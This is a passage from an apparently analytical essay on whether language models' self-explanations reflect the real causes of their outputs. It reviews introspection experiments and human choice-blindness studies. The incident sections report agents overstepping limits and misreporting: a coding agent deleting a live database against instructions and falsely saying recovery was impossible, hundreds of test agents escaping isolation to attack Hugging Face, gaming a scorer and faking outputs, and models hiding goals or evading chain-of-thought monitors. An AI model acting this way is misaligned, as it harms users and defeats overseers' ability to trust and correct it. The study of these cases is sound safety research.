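As with planted hints, false alarms matter as much as successes. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, notes that the production models in Lindsey's experiment gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If the true rate were 3 per cent, 100 trials would produce no false alarms only about one time in 20, so the rate is probably no higher than 3 per cent.

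For illustration, suppose a model detects one injection in five, has a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, and receives an injection in half of all trials. When it says that it noticed something, the probability that there was an injection is:

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 0.87

When the model reports noticing nothing, the probability is still about 45 per cent. Such a model's positive reports would be strong evidence, but its denials would be very weak evidence. A doctor who asked it whether a postcode had affected a diagnosis would learn little from a "no".

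*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the set-up with a prompt warning the model that half the trials will be controls, and it scores detecting an injection separately from naming the concept. The distinction is important because models are much better at detecting that something happened than at identifying it, according to research that Ferrara cites. Injections can also make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, which would look like detection. In another of the cited studies, models couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input. A model that notices only that something is unusual isn't much use to someone who wants to know what decided an answer.

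Ferrara then tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. For comparison, the experiment included unaltered runs, runs with random alterations meant to disrupt the model equally, and a copy of the model that was given only the visible text. The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen altered run would receive a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored about 0.5007, where guessing would give 0.5.

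They failed even though the information was in their activations. A simple program reading those activations could tell altered runs from unaltered ones 95.8 per cent of the time in one model and 75 per cent in another. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the eight models, always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but it expressed less confidence in that answer when something had. Its confidence distinguished the two kinds of run with a score of 0.647.

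The control for disruption worked as intended in only one of the models. It is meant to stop testers from crediting a model for noticing general damage, so the flaw would be more serious if the models had succeeded. These models were also much smaller than the largest commercial ones, and Ferrara leaves open whether larger models would do better. But the result means we can't assume that a model can report the information it contains. For models like these, a hospital might learn more by reading their activations than by asking them.

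### Looking for the cause inside the explanation

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) investigated whether an explanation written after an answer draws on the cause of that answer. This is closer to the doctor's question than experiments with injected thoughts, which are artificial and don't determine a diagnosis. The cause was a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded a particular option was correct. That option was always wrong.

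Without this sentence, three models chose the named option about 22 per cent of the time on 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Adding it raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when asked why they had chosen the option, three of the four models in the study credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth in 6.4 per cent. The larger models in Young's experiment acknowledged hints in their working far more often. The question asking why ended with the word "Because", which may also have led the models to give a reason about the subject rather than the expert.

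The model might not have used the expert's opinion when writing its explanation, or it might have used the opinion without mentioning it. To distinguish these possibilities, Eftekharizadeh looked for three signs that the opinion was still having an effect: a few internal parts of the model carry most of that effect, moving activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage changes the explanation, and a simple calculation on the activations can identify which option the expert named.

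Any of these signs can have another cause. Moving activations from any source into a model will disturb what it writes, even if those activations have nothing to do with what is being tested. Each test therefore needs a comparison that removes the expert's particular choice while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

In the strongest case among the three main models, altering the activations along a direction associated with the expert's choice had a large effect, much larger than using a random direction of similar shape. This would ordinarily count as a success, but Eftekharizadeh also repeated the procedure with the labels scrambled, so that the direction could no longer represent what the expert had said. The scrambled-label direction still produced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. None of the apparent successes in these three models held up in its own comparison. The fourth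 model passed on one measure, but the alterations compared were not the same size.

Nobody has shown that a model can access the cause of its answer through the routes tested, though other routes may exist. For the doctor, even an impressive demonstration that an answer and an explanation are connected is not enough unless the testers have shown that the connection depends on the particular cause she is asking about.

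### Preferences learned from choices

Age is a poor test of a model's self-knowledge because anyone would guess that it matters in heart disease. Atkinson and colleagues gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They extended an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) in which a model learns to choose on behalf of invented characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other features.

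Each character has five hidden weights between −100 and 100, which the researchers generated at random. An option's value to the character is:

U = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + p₃z₃ + p₄z₄ + p₅z₅

Here p is the weight on a feature and z is where the option falls in that feature's range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. In an invented example, Samsa has a weight of −100 on noise, 40 on price and 0 on every other feature, so he likes quiet, expensive machines. A machine at 0.2 for noise and 0.5 for price has a value of −20 + 20 = 0. One at 0.6 for noise and 0.9 for price has a value of −60 + 36 = −24, so he chooses the first.

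The training data contained only pairs of options and the correct choices, not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. It couldn't look back at its earlier choices, and common sense wouldn't help, since few people would guess that someone wants to pay more for a washing machine. The researchers also didn't reward the model for good reports.

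They calculated the weights that best explained the model's choices, then compared them with the weights the model was supposed to learn and with the weights it reported. Both comparisons use correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Stage of training | Match of choices to trained preferences | Match of reports to choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

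The model was the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and the figures are averages over 100 characters. At the first checkpoint, the model already chose well but could hardly report what it was basing its choices on. By the second, its choices had improved a little and its reports had improved a lot, so the two abilities developed at different times.

Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up somewhat opposite to the choices, and the researchers can't explain why. Among Gemma-4 models, only the 31-billion-parameter version produced good reports, and only under some training settings. Gemma-4's reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor, so the delay may be specific to Qwen3. The delay also depended on how the researchers asked. When they let the 32-billion-parameter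 Qwen3 model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, though they ran this check only once.

### Where the preferences are stored

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from one layer after another. At the later checkpoint, the model's performance began to depend on layers five or six places earlier than before. They suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can pick up a preference only if it is available early enough.

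They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to learn to report. When they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. Changing only later layers didn't help, so the improvement wasn't due simply to training fewer parameters. The experiment supports their suggestion about where preferences need to be, but they don't know why training moved them there in the larger model.

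Accurate reports can still be ungrounded, so the researchers also looked for a shared cause. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, but one started from the earlier checkpoint and the other from the later one. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model whose other parameters stay fixed. In every pair they kept, both models chose well, but only the one from the later checkpoint reported well.

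They then used a method called attribution patching. In effect, they turned the adapter up gradually from off to full strength and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting, which gave two lists of scores, d and r. If the same parts matter for both tasks, the lists will be similar. A standard measure of this is:

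similarity = Σ dᵢrᵢ / (√Σ dᵢ² × √Σ rᵢ²)

Suppose a toy adapter has three parts, and their scores for choosing are 3, 1 and 0. If their scores for reporting are 2, 2 and 0, the similarity is about 0.89. If the reporting scores are 0, 1 and 3, the similarity is 0.10, because choosing depends mostly on the first part and reporting mostly on the third.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate models, the 38th layer mattered most for both reporting and choosing. In the inaccurate models, the 38th layer mattered most for reporting but the 49th mattered most for choosing, so their reports may have drawn on the wrong part of the model for information about its preferences.

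Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts that scored highest for one task and giving the model the other task. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover a given share of the adapter's full effect. This comes close to the test that Šekrst's causation condition requires, since the experimenters changed the model rather than the question. A tester could also compare the two lists of scores without understanding the model's report, for example if it were in a language she couldn't read.

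### What the hidden preferences leave open

The similarity scores overlap too much for a hospital to use them on a single model. Atkinson and colleagues consider high similarity good evidence that a model's reports are accurate, but they don't consider low similarity strong evidence that the reports are inaccurate. A low score might come from what they call a correct confabulator, a model whose reports are true but have a different cause from its choices, as in the lucky reply about age.

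All the accurate models in the pairs came from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier, so the difference in similarity might reflect something else that changed between checkpoints. The researchers also made a comparison within the earlier checkpoint, which avoids this problem, because the model's reports there happened to be more accurate for some characters than for others. The effect was much weaker in this comparison. Similarity was slightly higher for those characters, but the correlation was only 0.197, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

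The task was also very simple. Real diagnoses don't follow a sum of five weighted features, and nobody knows the correct weights in advance. A model's report of its weights is closer to a general self-description than to an explanation of one answer. Even if the model correctly reported that it gives age a lot of weight, the doctor still wouldn't know whether age had changed the diagnosis for this particular man.

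Still, these models had learned something about themselves that they couldn't have gotten from the prompt or common sense. The experiment is better evidence that a language model can produce a grounded report than the studies of planted hints are.

### Training a model to report

If accurate reports sometimes develop by accident, developers might be able to produce them deliberately. Barez and colleagues list six directions for research on models' workings, one of which is models that interpret themselves. Training a model to report accurately requires a way to establish what it should have reported, and proposals differ mainly in their source for the correct report.

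Li and colleagues (2025) took the evidence for judging a model's explanations from inside the model. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the approach with a model completing the sentence "Paris is the capital of". Researchers replace some of the model's activations with those from the same sentence about Rome and see whether "France" becomes "Italy". If it does, those activations carried the information about the country. Researchers can then ask the model which layer retrieves the location of Paris, and training favours explanations that account for the effect of the replacement. Atkinson and colleagues report that a model needed much less training data to explain itself than to explain another model. That may be a sign that a model has privileged access to its own workings, although its similarity to itself could also help.

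Other researchers plant the fact that the model is meant to report. Ferrara cites work that trained models to report implanted behaviours. One model was also trained to report alterations to its own activations. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, including kinds of alteration that weren't in its training. Untrained models had failed at this task. So training can connect an internal state to a report, and the connection can work for new examples of the same kind of event. These results don't show whether it would help the model explain a diagnosis.

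OpenAI's "confessions", a method from 2025, rewards a model for admitting its failures. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and another model judges whether the report is honest. The reward for the report doesn't depend on the quality of the answer, so admitting a failure doesn't lower the model's reward. This removes one incentive to hide failures, but the judge can reward an honest report only if it can find out what happened. It can often tell from the answer that the model broke an instruction, but not that the model relied on a patient's postcode.

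Pres and colleagues propose a more general aim, which they call self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each of a model's outputs separately. They would also score whether several outputs fit together, including whether the model's descriptions of itself fit what it does. In one version, training maximises:

L + λ × E[φ]

L is the score from ordinary training, and λ sets how much consistency counts. The term φ is 0 when a set of outputs is consistent and −1 when it isn't, and E is the average over many such sets. If age was decisive according to the model's working, the trainers change the patient's age and check whether the answer changes as the working implies.

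This method uses the model's own behaviour as the standard, so nobody has to write correct explanations. But it checks only the factors that the model mentions. An explanation that cites age would pass even if the postcode also mattered, unless the trainers thought of changing the postcode too. A model could also avoid contradicting itself by being vague, for example by saying that it weighed everything carefully. Pres and colleagues therefore want developers to keep rewarding helpful and specific answers as well.

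Training for consistency can also change a model's behaviour instead of its report. Pres and colleagues welcome either change, since a model that describes itself as fair could be trained to be fair. Their paper argues for the approach but reports no experiments. They hope that training a model on some kinds of consistency would make it more consistent in general, just as training models on some instructions taught them to follow others. They also cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

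### Whether training spoils the evidence

If a developer rewards a model for its explanations, a good explanation may show only that the model has learned what earns a reward. Training can also make reports worse. Anthropic studied a version of Claude that had been trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known biases in the program that scored its replies. Training had also penalised the model for mentioning those biases. It was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but researchers found signs of the goal in its activations.

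Whether rewarding a model for its explanations makes them less accurate depends on what the grader can check. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the model's answer depended on age for 80 patients and on cholesterol for 20. A grader who only reads the explanations might give full marks to a model that always names age, because age always sounds sensible. A grader who reruns the model on each profile with a different age, and then with a different cholesterol reading, would mark 20 of those explanations wrong. The model could then score higher only by telling the two groups apart, which is what the doctor needs it to do.

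A trainee's judgement of heart sounds still has value after a teacher corrects it. The corrections are based on scans rather than on what the teacher likes to hear, so they make the judgement more sensitive to the heart. Pres and colleagues accept that training on human approval would bring back the usual problems, and that plausible explanations are especially likely to win undeserved approval. They recommend using human feedback sparingly.

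In verified training, the trainers can check only causes they have thought of, so a model might learn to report the influence of age and cholesterol very accurately but leave out the timing of the heartbeats. It might also memorise facts about itself, such as that it usually goes by age, instead of basing its reports on what happened in each case. Testers could look for this by retraining how the model diagnoses without retraining its explanations. Explanations grounded in each case would change with the diagnoses, so outdated explanations would point to memorisation.

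A model might learn to recognise when someone is checking it. Pres and colleagues discuss this possibility and reply that a deception is harder to keep up across many varied checks. They add that a model trained to explain its behaviour faithfully might report that it intended to deceive. This second point is too optimistic as a defence, because it assumes that the training has already worked. It is safer to keep some tests, and some ways of looking inside the model, out of the training. The hidden-preference experiment is persuasive partly because nobody had rewarded the reports it measured.

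### Whether any of this is introspection

Atkinson and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded. Some philosophers use it more loosely, and say that a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that it can use to guide its behaviour. Zakharova calls this the lightweight account in *Missing the Subject*. She argues that it leaves out what makes introspection special, and that language models don't introspect even if their reports depend on their internal states.

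Zakharova first argues that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists throughout. Derek Parfit held that a person persists because her psychological states, such as memories and lasting beliefs, are causally connected in the right way. A conversation with a model continues only because the software supplies the earlier text at every turn, and Zakharova compares that text to an external record. On this argument, a model's talk about its thoughts is like a fictional character's diary, which can be full of self-examination even though the character doesn't exist.

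The second argument allows for a subject that lasts only a moment. Someone who introspects can be wrong about whether she is hungry or bored, but it seems she can't correctly detect hunger and be mistaken about whose it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that estimates its temperature from a paragraph it wrote lacks this immunity, because it could make the same estimate from another model's paragraph. Zakharova suggests comparing how well models judge their own text and other models' text, much as Song and colleagues did with temperature.

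This objection applies less well to the hidden preferences, because no text in the conversation revealed them. But the prompt told the model to imagine being somebody else, such as Prometheus choosing a hotel. If the model reports a strong dislike of noise, that dislike might belong to the character rather than to the model.

Finally, Zakharova objects that the lightweight account counts too much as introspection. A smart heating system can monitor the temperature of every room, adjust it and send reports to its owner's phone, and nobody thinks it introspects. Defenders can reply that room temperatures aren't mental states. She answers that if the temperatures matched a person's mental states closely enough, the account would imply that the person could introspect by reading the thermostats.

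This dispute matters to someone who wants to know whether models are conscious, because philosophers have treated introspection as a special source of evidence about consciousness. It matters much less to the doctor. If a model's explanations reliably depended on what determined its diagnoses, then whatever philosophers called those explanations, she could rely on them as she would on an instrument.

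Misidentification does matter to her, though, because a model might explain someone else's diagnosis as though it were its own. She could test for this by pasting in a colleague's diagnosis as the model's earlier reply.

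## Self-reports from systems in use

Outside experiments, people mostly ask an AI system for its reasons after something has gone wrong. No researcher has planted a known cause for the system's behavior, so people can only check its account against whatever records exist. But the consequences are real, and the system has often taken actions that can be compared with its account.

### A database that could be restored

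In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write text. The agent deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, when it had instructions to change nothing. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that rolling back to an earlier one was impossible. The agent was wrong, and the rollback worked.

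The agent may have been able to find out whether a rollback would restore the data. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, says a rollback covers "any database changes". But it also refers to the user's "development environment", and the agent had deleted live data, so a careful reader might still have been unsure. Fortune reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. In either case, it should have told him that it didn't know.

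The claim about the rollback concerned Replit's software, but the agent also gave a reason for its own actions. According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin pressed it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission". A log of its commands could confirm that it ran them without permission, but not that it panicked. An engineer who deleted a client's data might well say he panicked, and the agent may simply have imitated such accounts.

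Lemkin's questions may have encouraged this kind of answer. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, points out that Lemkin berated the agent and asked it to write an apology to Replit's support staff. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, he also had it rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. These requests presuppose guilt, and an apology usually includes an account of what the person was thinking. One could test the confession by giving the same log and angry questions to a model that had deleted nothing. If that model also claimed to have panicked, the original confession would be no evidence about why the agent acted.

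### Grok's explanations of its suspension

In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When users asked Grok why, it gave at least three contradictory answers, by Gizmodo's count. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* lists technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct and incorrect answers that users had reported among the reasons Grok gave. NDTV quotes another message in which Grok wrote that it "was never suspended" and that a screenshot of the suspension was fake. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason for it.

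Musk's second remark is plausible whether or not Grok can introspect. X suspended the account, so the cause was a decision by X's staff or software. Grok could not have discovered that cause by examining its own computation, even with perfect access to it. It would have needed to find the explanation in its instructions or some other text, and if that text included users' guesses, Grok may have repeated them.

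In one answer about its own behaviour, Grok told a reporter from the news agency AFP that an update in July had loosened its filters and made it speak more bluntly about subjects such as Gaza. This may be true, but a model has no memory of how an earlier version would have answered. Any evidence it had of the change would have to come from reading about the update or comparing old and new replies, as anyone else's would.

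If three explanations exclude one another, at least two are false, so contradictions can show that some reports are false even when nobody knows the true cause. The cause of Grok's suspension remained unclear. Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that there was no official explanation, while Gizmodo reports that X referred vaguely to "inappropriate posts".

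A user who asked Grok only once would have seen no contradiction. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model may describe its own capabilities differently each time it receives an identical prompt. Asking several times is therefore an easy way to look for contradictions, which show that something is wrong. Finding none doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because consistent answers may only reflect a habit, as with the model that always names age.

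### Why agents joined an attack

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which Fenoglio used to discuss responsibility, left a much fuller record. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness, which was impossible for many of the programs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

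In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Unlike Lemkin's agent, these agents wrote down their reasoning while they worked, before anyone accused them of wrongdoing.

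The investigators had a language model identify the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the test's automated scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
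| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts add up to 367 reasons, an average of between three and four per agent. They show which reasons the agents wrote about, but not which one led each agent to act. The language model also chose a main motive for each agent. This was the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail and warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

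The table also covers only agents that joined. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for at least four hours took part, so at most 53 stayed out. If the agents that stayed out wanted to learn about the scorer just as much, this motive can't explain why some agents joined and others didn't, though it may still have contributed to every decision to join.

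### Comparing the reasons with the actions

The best evidence that the agents' stated reasons affected their behaviour comes from a mistake they made about how they would be scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without using the specified weakness. They could have submitted those answers and received full marks, but they wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, which OpenAI had not set it up to do.

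The agents acted as if the check existed. Some warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task, because it would then appear in their transcripts. Hundreds of them worked for days on ways to fool the scorer. This would make little sense for agents that wanted a high score and expected no check. Their belief in the check can explain this behavior even though no check existed. Wijk and colleagues didn't carefully investigate what the agents finally submitted, so this evidence only covers what they did before submitting.

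Another agent's behaviour changed when its stated reason failed. Its reason for the attack was that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test, and it assigned other agents to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Leite would expect this of someone committed to the reason. But the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

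Ethical concerns, by contrast, rarely changed the agents' behavior much. Many agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part for this reason, and another continued but avoided disrupting Hugging Face's machines. Most carried on regardless, including one that wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." So if a doctor read in a model's reasoning that it should be careful about using a patient's postcode, the doctor would still need to check whether the model had been careful.

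To make such comparisons, the investigators had to connect each agent's reasoning with its messages and actions. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. They tested this method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the others. The estimates were typically off by about 12 seconds, but some were off by hours where there were few clock readings. The investigators didn't check every stated intention. For example, one agent wrote that it would honour a promise to sacrifice its own task for the others, but they never confirmed that it did.

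At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained command outputs that agents had faked. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also found no evidence that agents were planning to manipulate their own chains of thought. That is only mildly reassuring, because they looked for it in the chains of thought, where an agent might not have mentioned such a plan.

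### How the investigators read the transcripts

Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices to study the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

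The investigators also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem. A person who read only the summaries would be relying on one system's sympathetic account of another's reasons.

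Wijk and colleagues say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. In a post archived by The Code, one of the investigators claims a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the reasoning on some important topics. The word "aggregate" is important because the table could be wrong about a dozen of the 100 agents and still be right that most of them wrote about the scorer. But nobody could use it to say with confidence why a particular agent had joined.

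### Which cases get examined

At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. These contained roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity related to the attack. The investigators learned that agents had successfully faked some of the records only after OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simpler search. OpenAI also chose the dates they could study and limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the reasoning. The investigators report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they mark.

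Selection affects collections of incidents as well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found deceptive behaviour in about 25 of 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. Something had already gone wrong in all 44, so the proportion doesn't show how often agents deceive people in their ordinary work. Likewise, Replit and Grok made the news because their statements were so strange. To estimate how often a system's explanations are false, researchers would have to sample cases without knowing how they turned out, and then establish the true cause in each one.

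Records also can't show directly what a system would have done in other circumstances. The investigators had no access to the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. With access, they could have repeated the test while telling the agents that nobody would check how they had obtained their answers. If the agents had then submitted the answers without attacking Hugging Face, that would have been much stronger evidence that concern about the scorer had led to the attack. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether agents would have been willing to do worse under different conditions, which was outside the scope of this one.

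### What developers say about reasoning text

Developers read chains of thought to check whether their models are misbehaving. METR's risk report describes a case from an Anthropic system card, a document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. An agent that had cheated on a task widened a confidence interval to make its solution "look plausible". In its reasoning, the agent mentioned that a person would review the work. Someone who saw only the result might have mistaken the wider interval for caution.

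OpenAI has become less confident that models' chains of thought will remain informative. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents. In early 2026, OpenAI found that models struggled to control their chains of thought. It took this as encouraging, since a model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily keep things out of it.

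On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra's monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, had decreased. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that in its alignment evaluations Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol.

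In August, OpenAI nevertheless announced that it was expanding its monitoring of chains of thought, and it now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. These positions are compatible because a model's statement that it is cheating is still good evidence of cheating, even though the absence of such a statement is now less informative.

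This makes one of OpenAI's more encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose, for example, that Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases, while Astra received 40 flags. Astra may have misbehaved 50 times, with the monitor still catching 80 per cent, or 100 times, with the monitor catching only 40 per cent. The second possibility matters only to the extent that the monitor depends on what the model writes, because some misbehaviour, such as deleting a database, leaves evidence whether or not the model mentions it.

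## Evidence from people: human self-reports and judgements about AI knowledge

When shown evidence that AI models invent reasons, people often reply that humans are no better. The doctor's colleagues also explain their diagnoses, and she seldom checks whether the explanations are true. If she trusts her colleagues anyway, it may seem unfair to demand more of a model.

### How well people explain their own judgements

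*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On this account, someone explaining why she did something works out what would plausibly make a person do it and reports that, rather than remembering how it came about.

In one of their experiments, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file mentioned each of four facts: that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant. The readers rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. Then they reported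 how each of the five factors had influenced each rating.

Different readers saw different versions, so the experimenters could calculate the average effect of a fact by comparing the ratings of readers who had it with those of readers who didn't. They also questioned observers who never saw a file. An observer might have to say, for example, how knowing that someone was attractive would influence how much she liked her. The table gives correlations across the five facts:

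| Judgement | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where it is common knowledge that an academic record should count, but very inaccurate about the other three judgements. The observers did about as well as the readers on all four, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same common theories about what influences people. They propose that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Tests of privileged access in models are based on the same idea.

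The correlation of 0.14 is based on only five facts. If we treat them as a sample of all the facts the experimenters could have varied, it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The averages also hide differences between individuals. Suppose every reader underestimated how much expecting to meet the applicant influenced her, but the readers it influenced most reported slightly more influence than the others. The average report would be wrong, but each report would still contain some information about the woman who gave it, which is the kind of information a doctor wants about a particular diagnosis.

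In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs raised the average rate of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Hardly anyone mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. Students said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number who had been influenced, and got results from 0 to 244 per cent for different words. So people missed real influences and also reported influences that weren't there. Most planted-hint tests on models don't count the second kind of error.

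People report their reasons more accurately when they have been taught how to decide. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Nearly all the studies found at least some match between the weight these professionals said they gave each piece of information and the weight their decisions implied. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the professionals were reciting rules from their training and could have given the same weights before seeing any cases. A cardiologist who says he relied on the ST segment may be right for the same reason, if he follows the rules he learned. A language model can recite those rules too, but testers still have to check whether it follows them.

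### Explaining a choice one never made

Psychologists have tried something on people that is much like passing off a colleague's diagnosis as the model's own.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face that the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. The figure rose to at most 26 per cent when it included participants who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Even when participants had unlimited time and the two faces were very different, they immediately noticed no more than 27 per cent of switches.

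Some participants gave reasons that could only have come from the swapped-in photograph. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman claimed to have chosen her for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, such as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched scored the explanations for confidence, detail and emotion, and found no difference between switched and unswitched trials. True and invented explanations can sound the same, so this result doesn't establish the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which people usually invent their reasons even for choices they really made.

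Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tested the idea in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers tasted jam and smelled tea from jars that opened at both ends so the samples could be switched. Shoppers objected at once in about 14 per cent of the switched trials. They detected about a third of the switches by the most generous count, which included remarks that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers detected no more than half of the switches. Those promised their chosen product as a gift were no better at detecting switches, and for tea they detected fewer than the others, 20 per cent compared with 46.

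Researchers call this choice blindness, but *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) argues that many participants do notice the switch. Its two experiments, with 41 and 23 people, used pictures on a computer and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after a switch whether or not the participant reported it, and participants often kept quiet about switches they had noticed. The paper attributes their silence to reluctance to speak up. Petter Johansson had earlier told the BPS Research Digest that interviews with his participants ruled out the possibility that they were afraid to say something odd was going on. But someone too embarrassed to mention the switch at the time might also be too embarrassed to admit in an interview that they had noticed it.

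The pupil measurements are inconclusive too. A wider pupil shows that something in the person registered the switch, but she may still have been unable to report it. Similarly, a simple program could detect alterations in the activations of Ferrara's models, although the models couldn't report them. Some comparisons also rest on very few people. In the first experiment, only 11 participants provided usable data for switches that they reported neither at the time nor afterwards.

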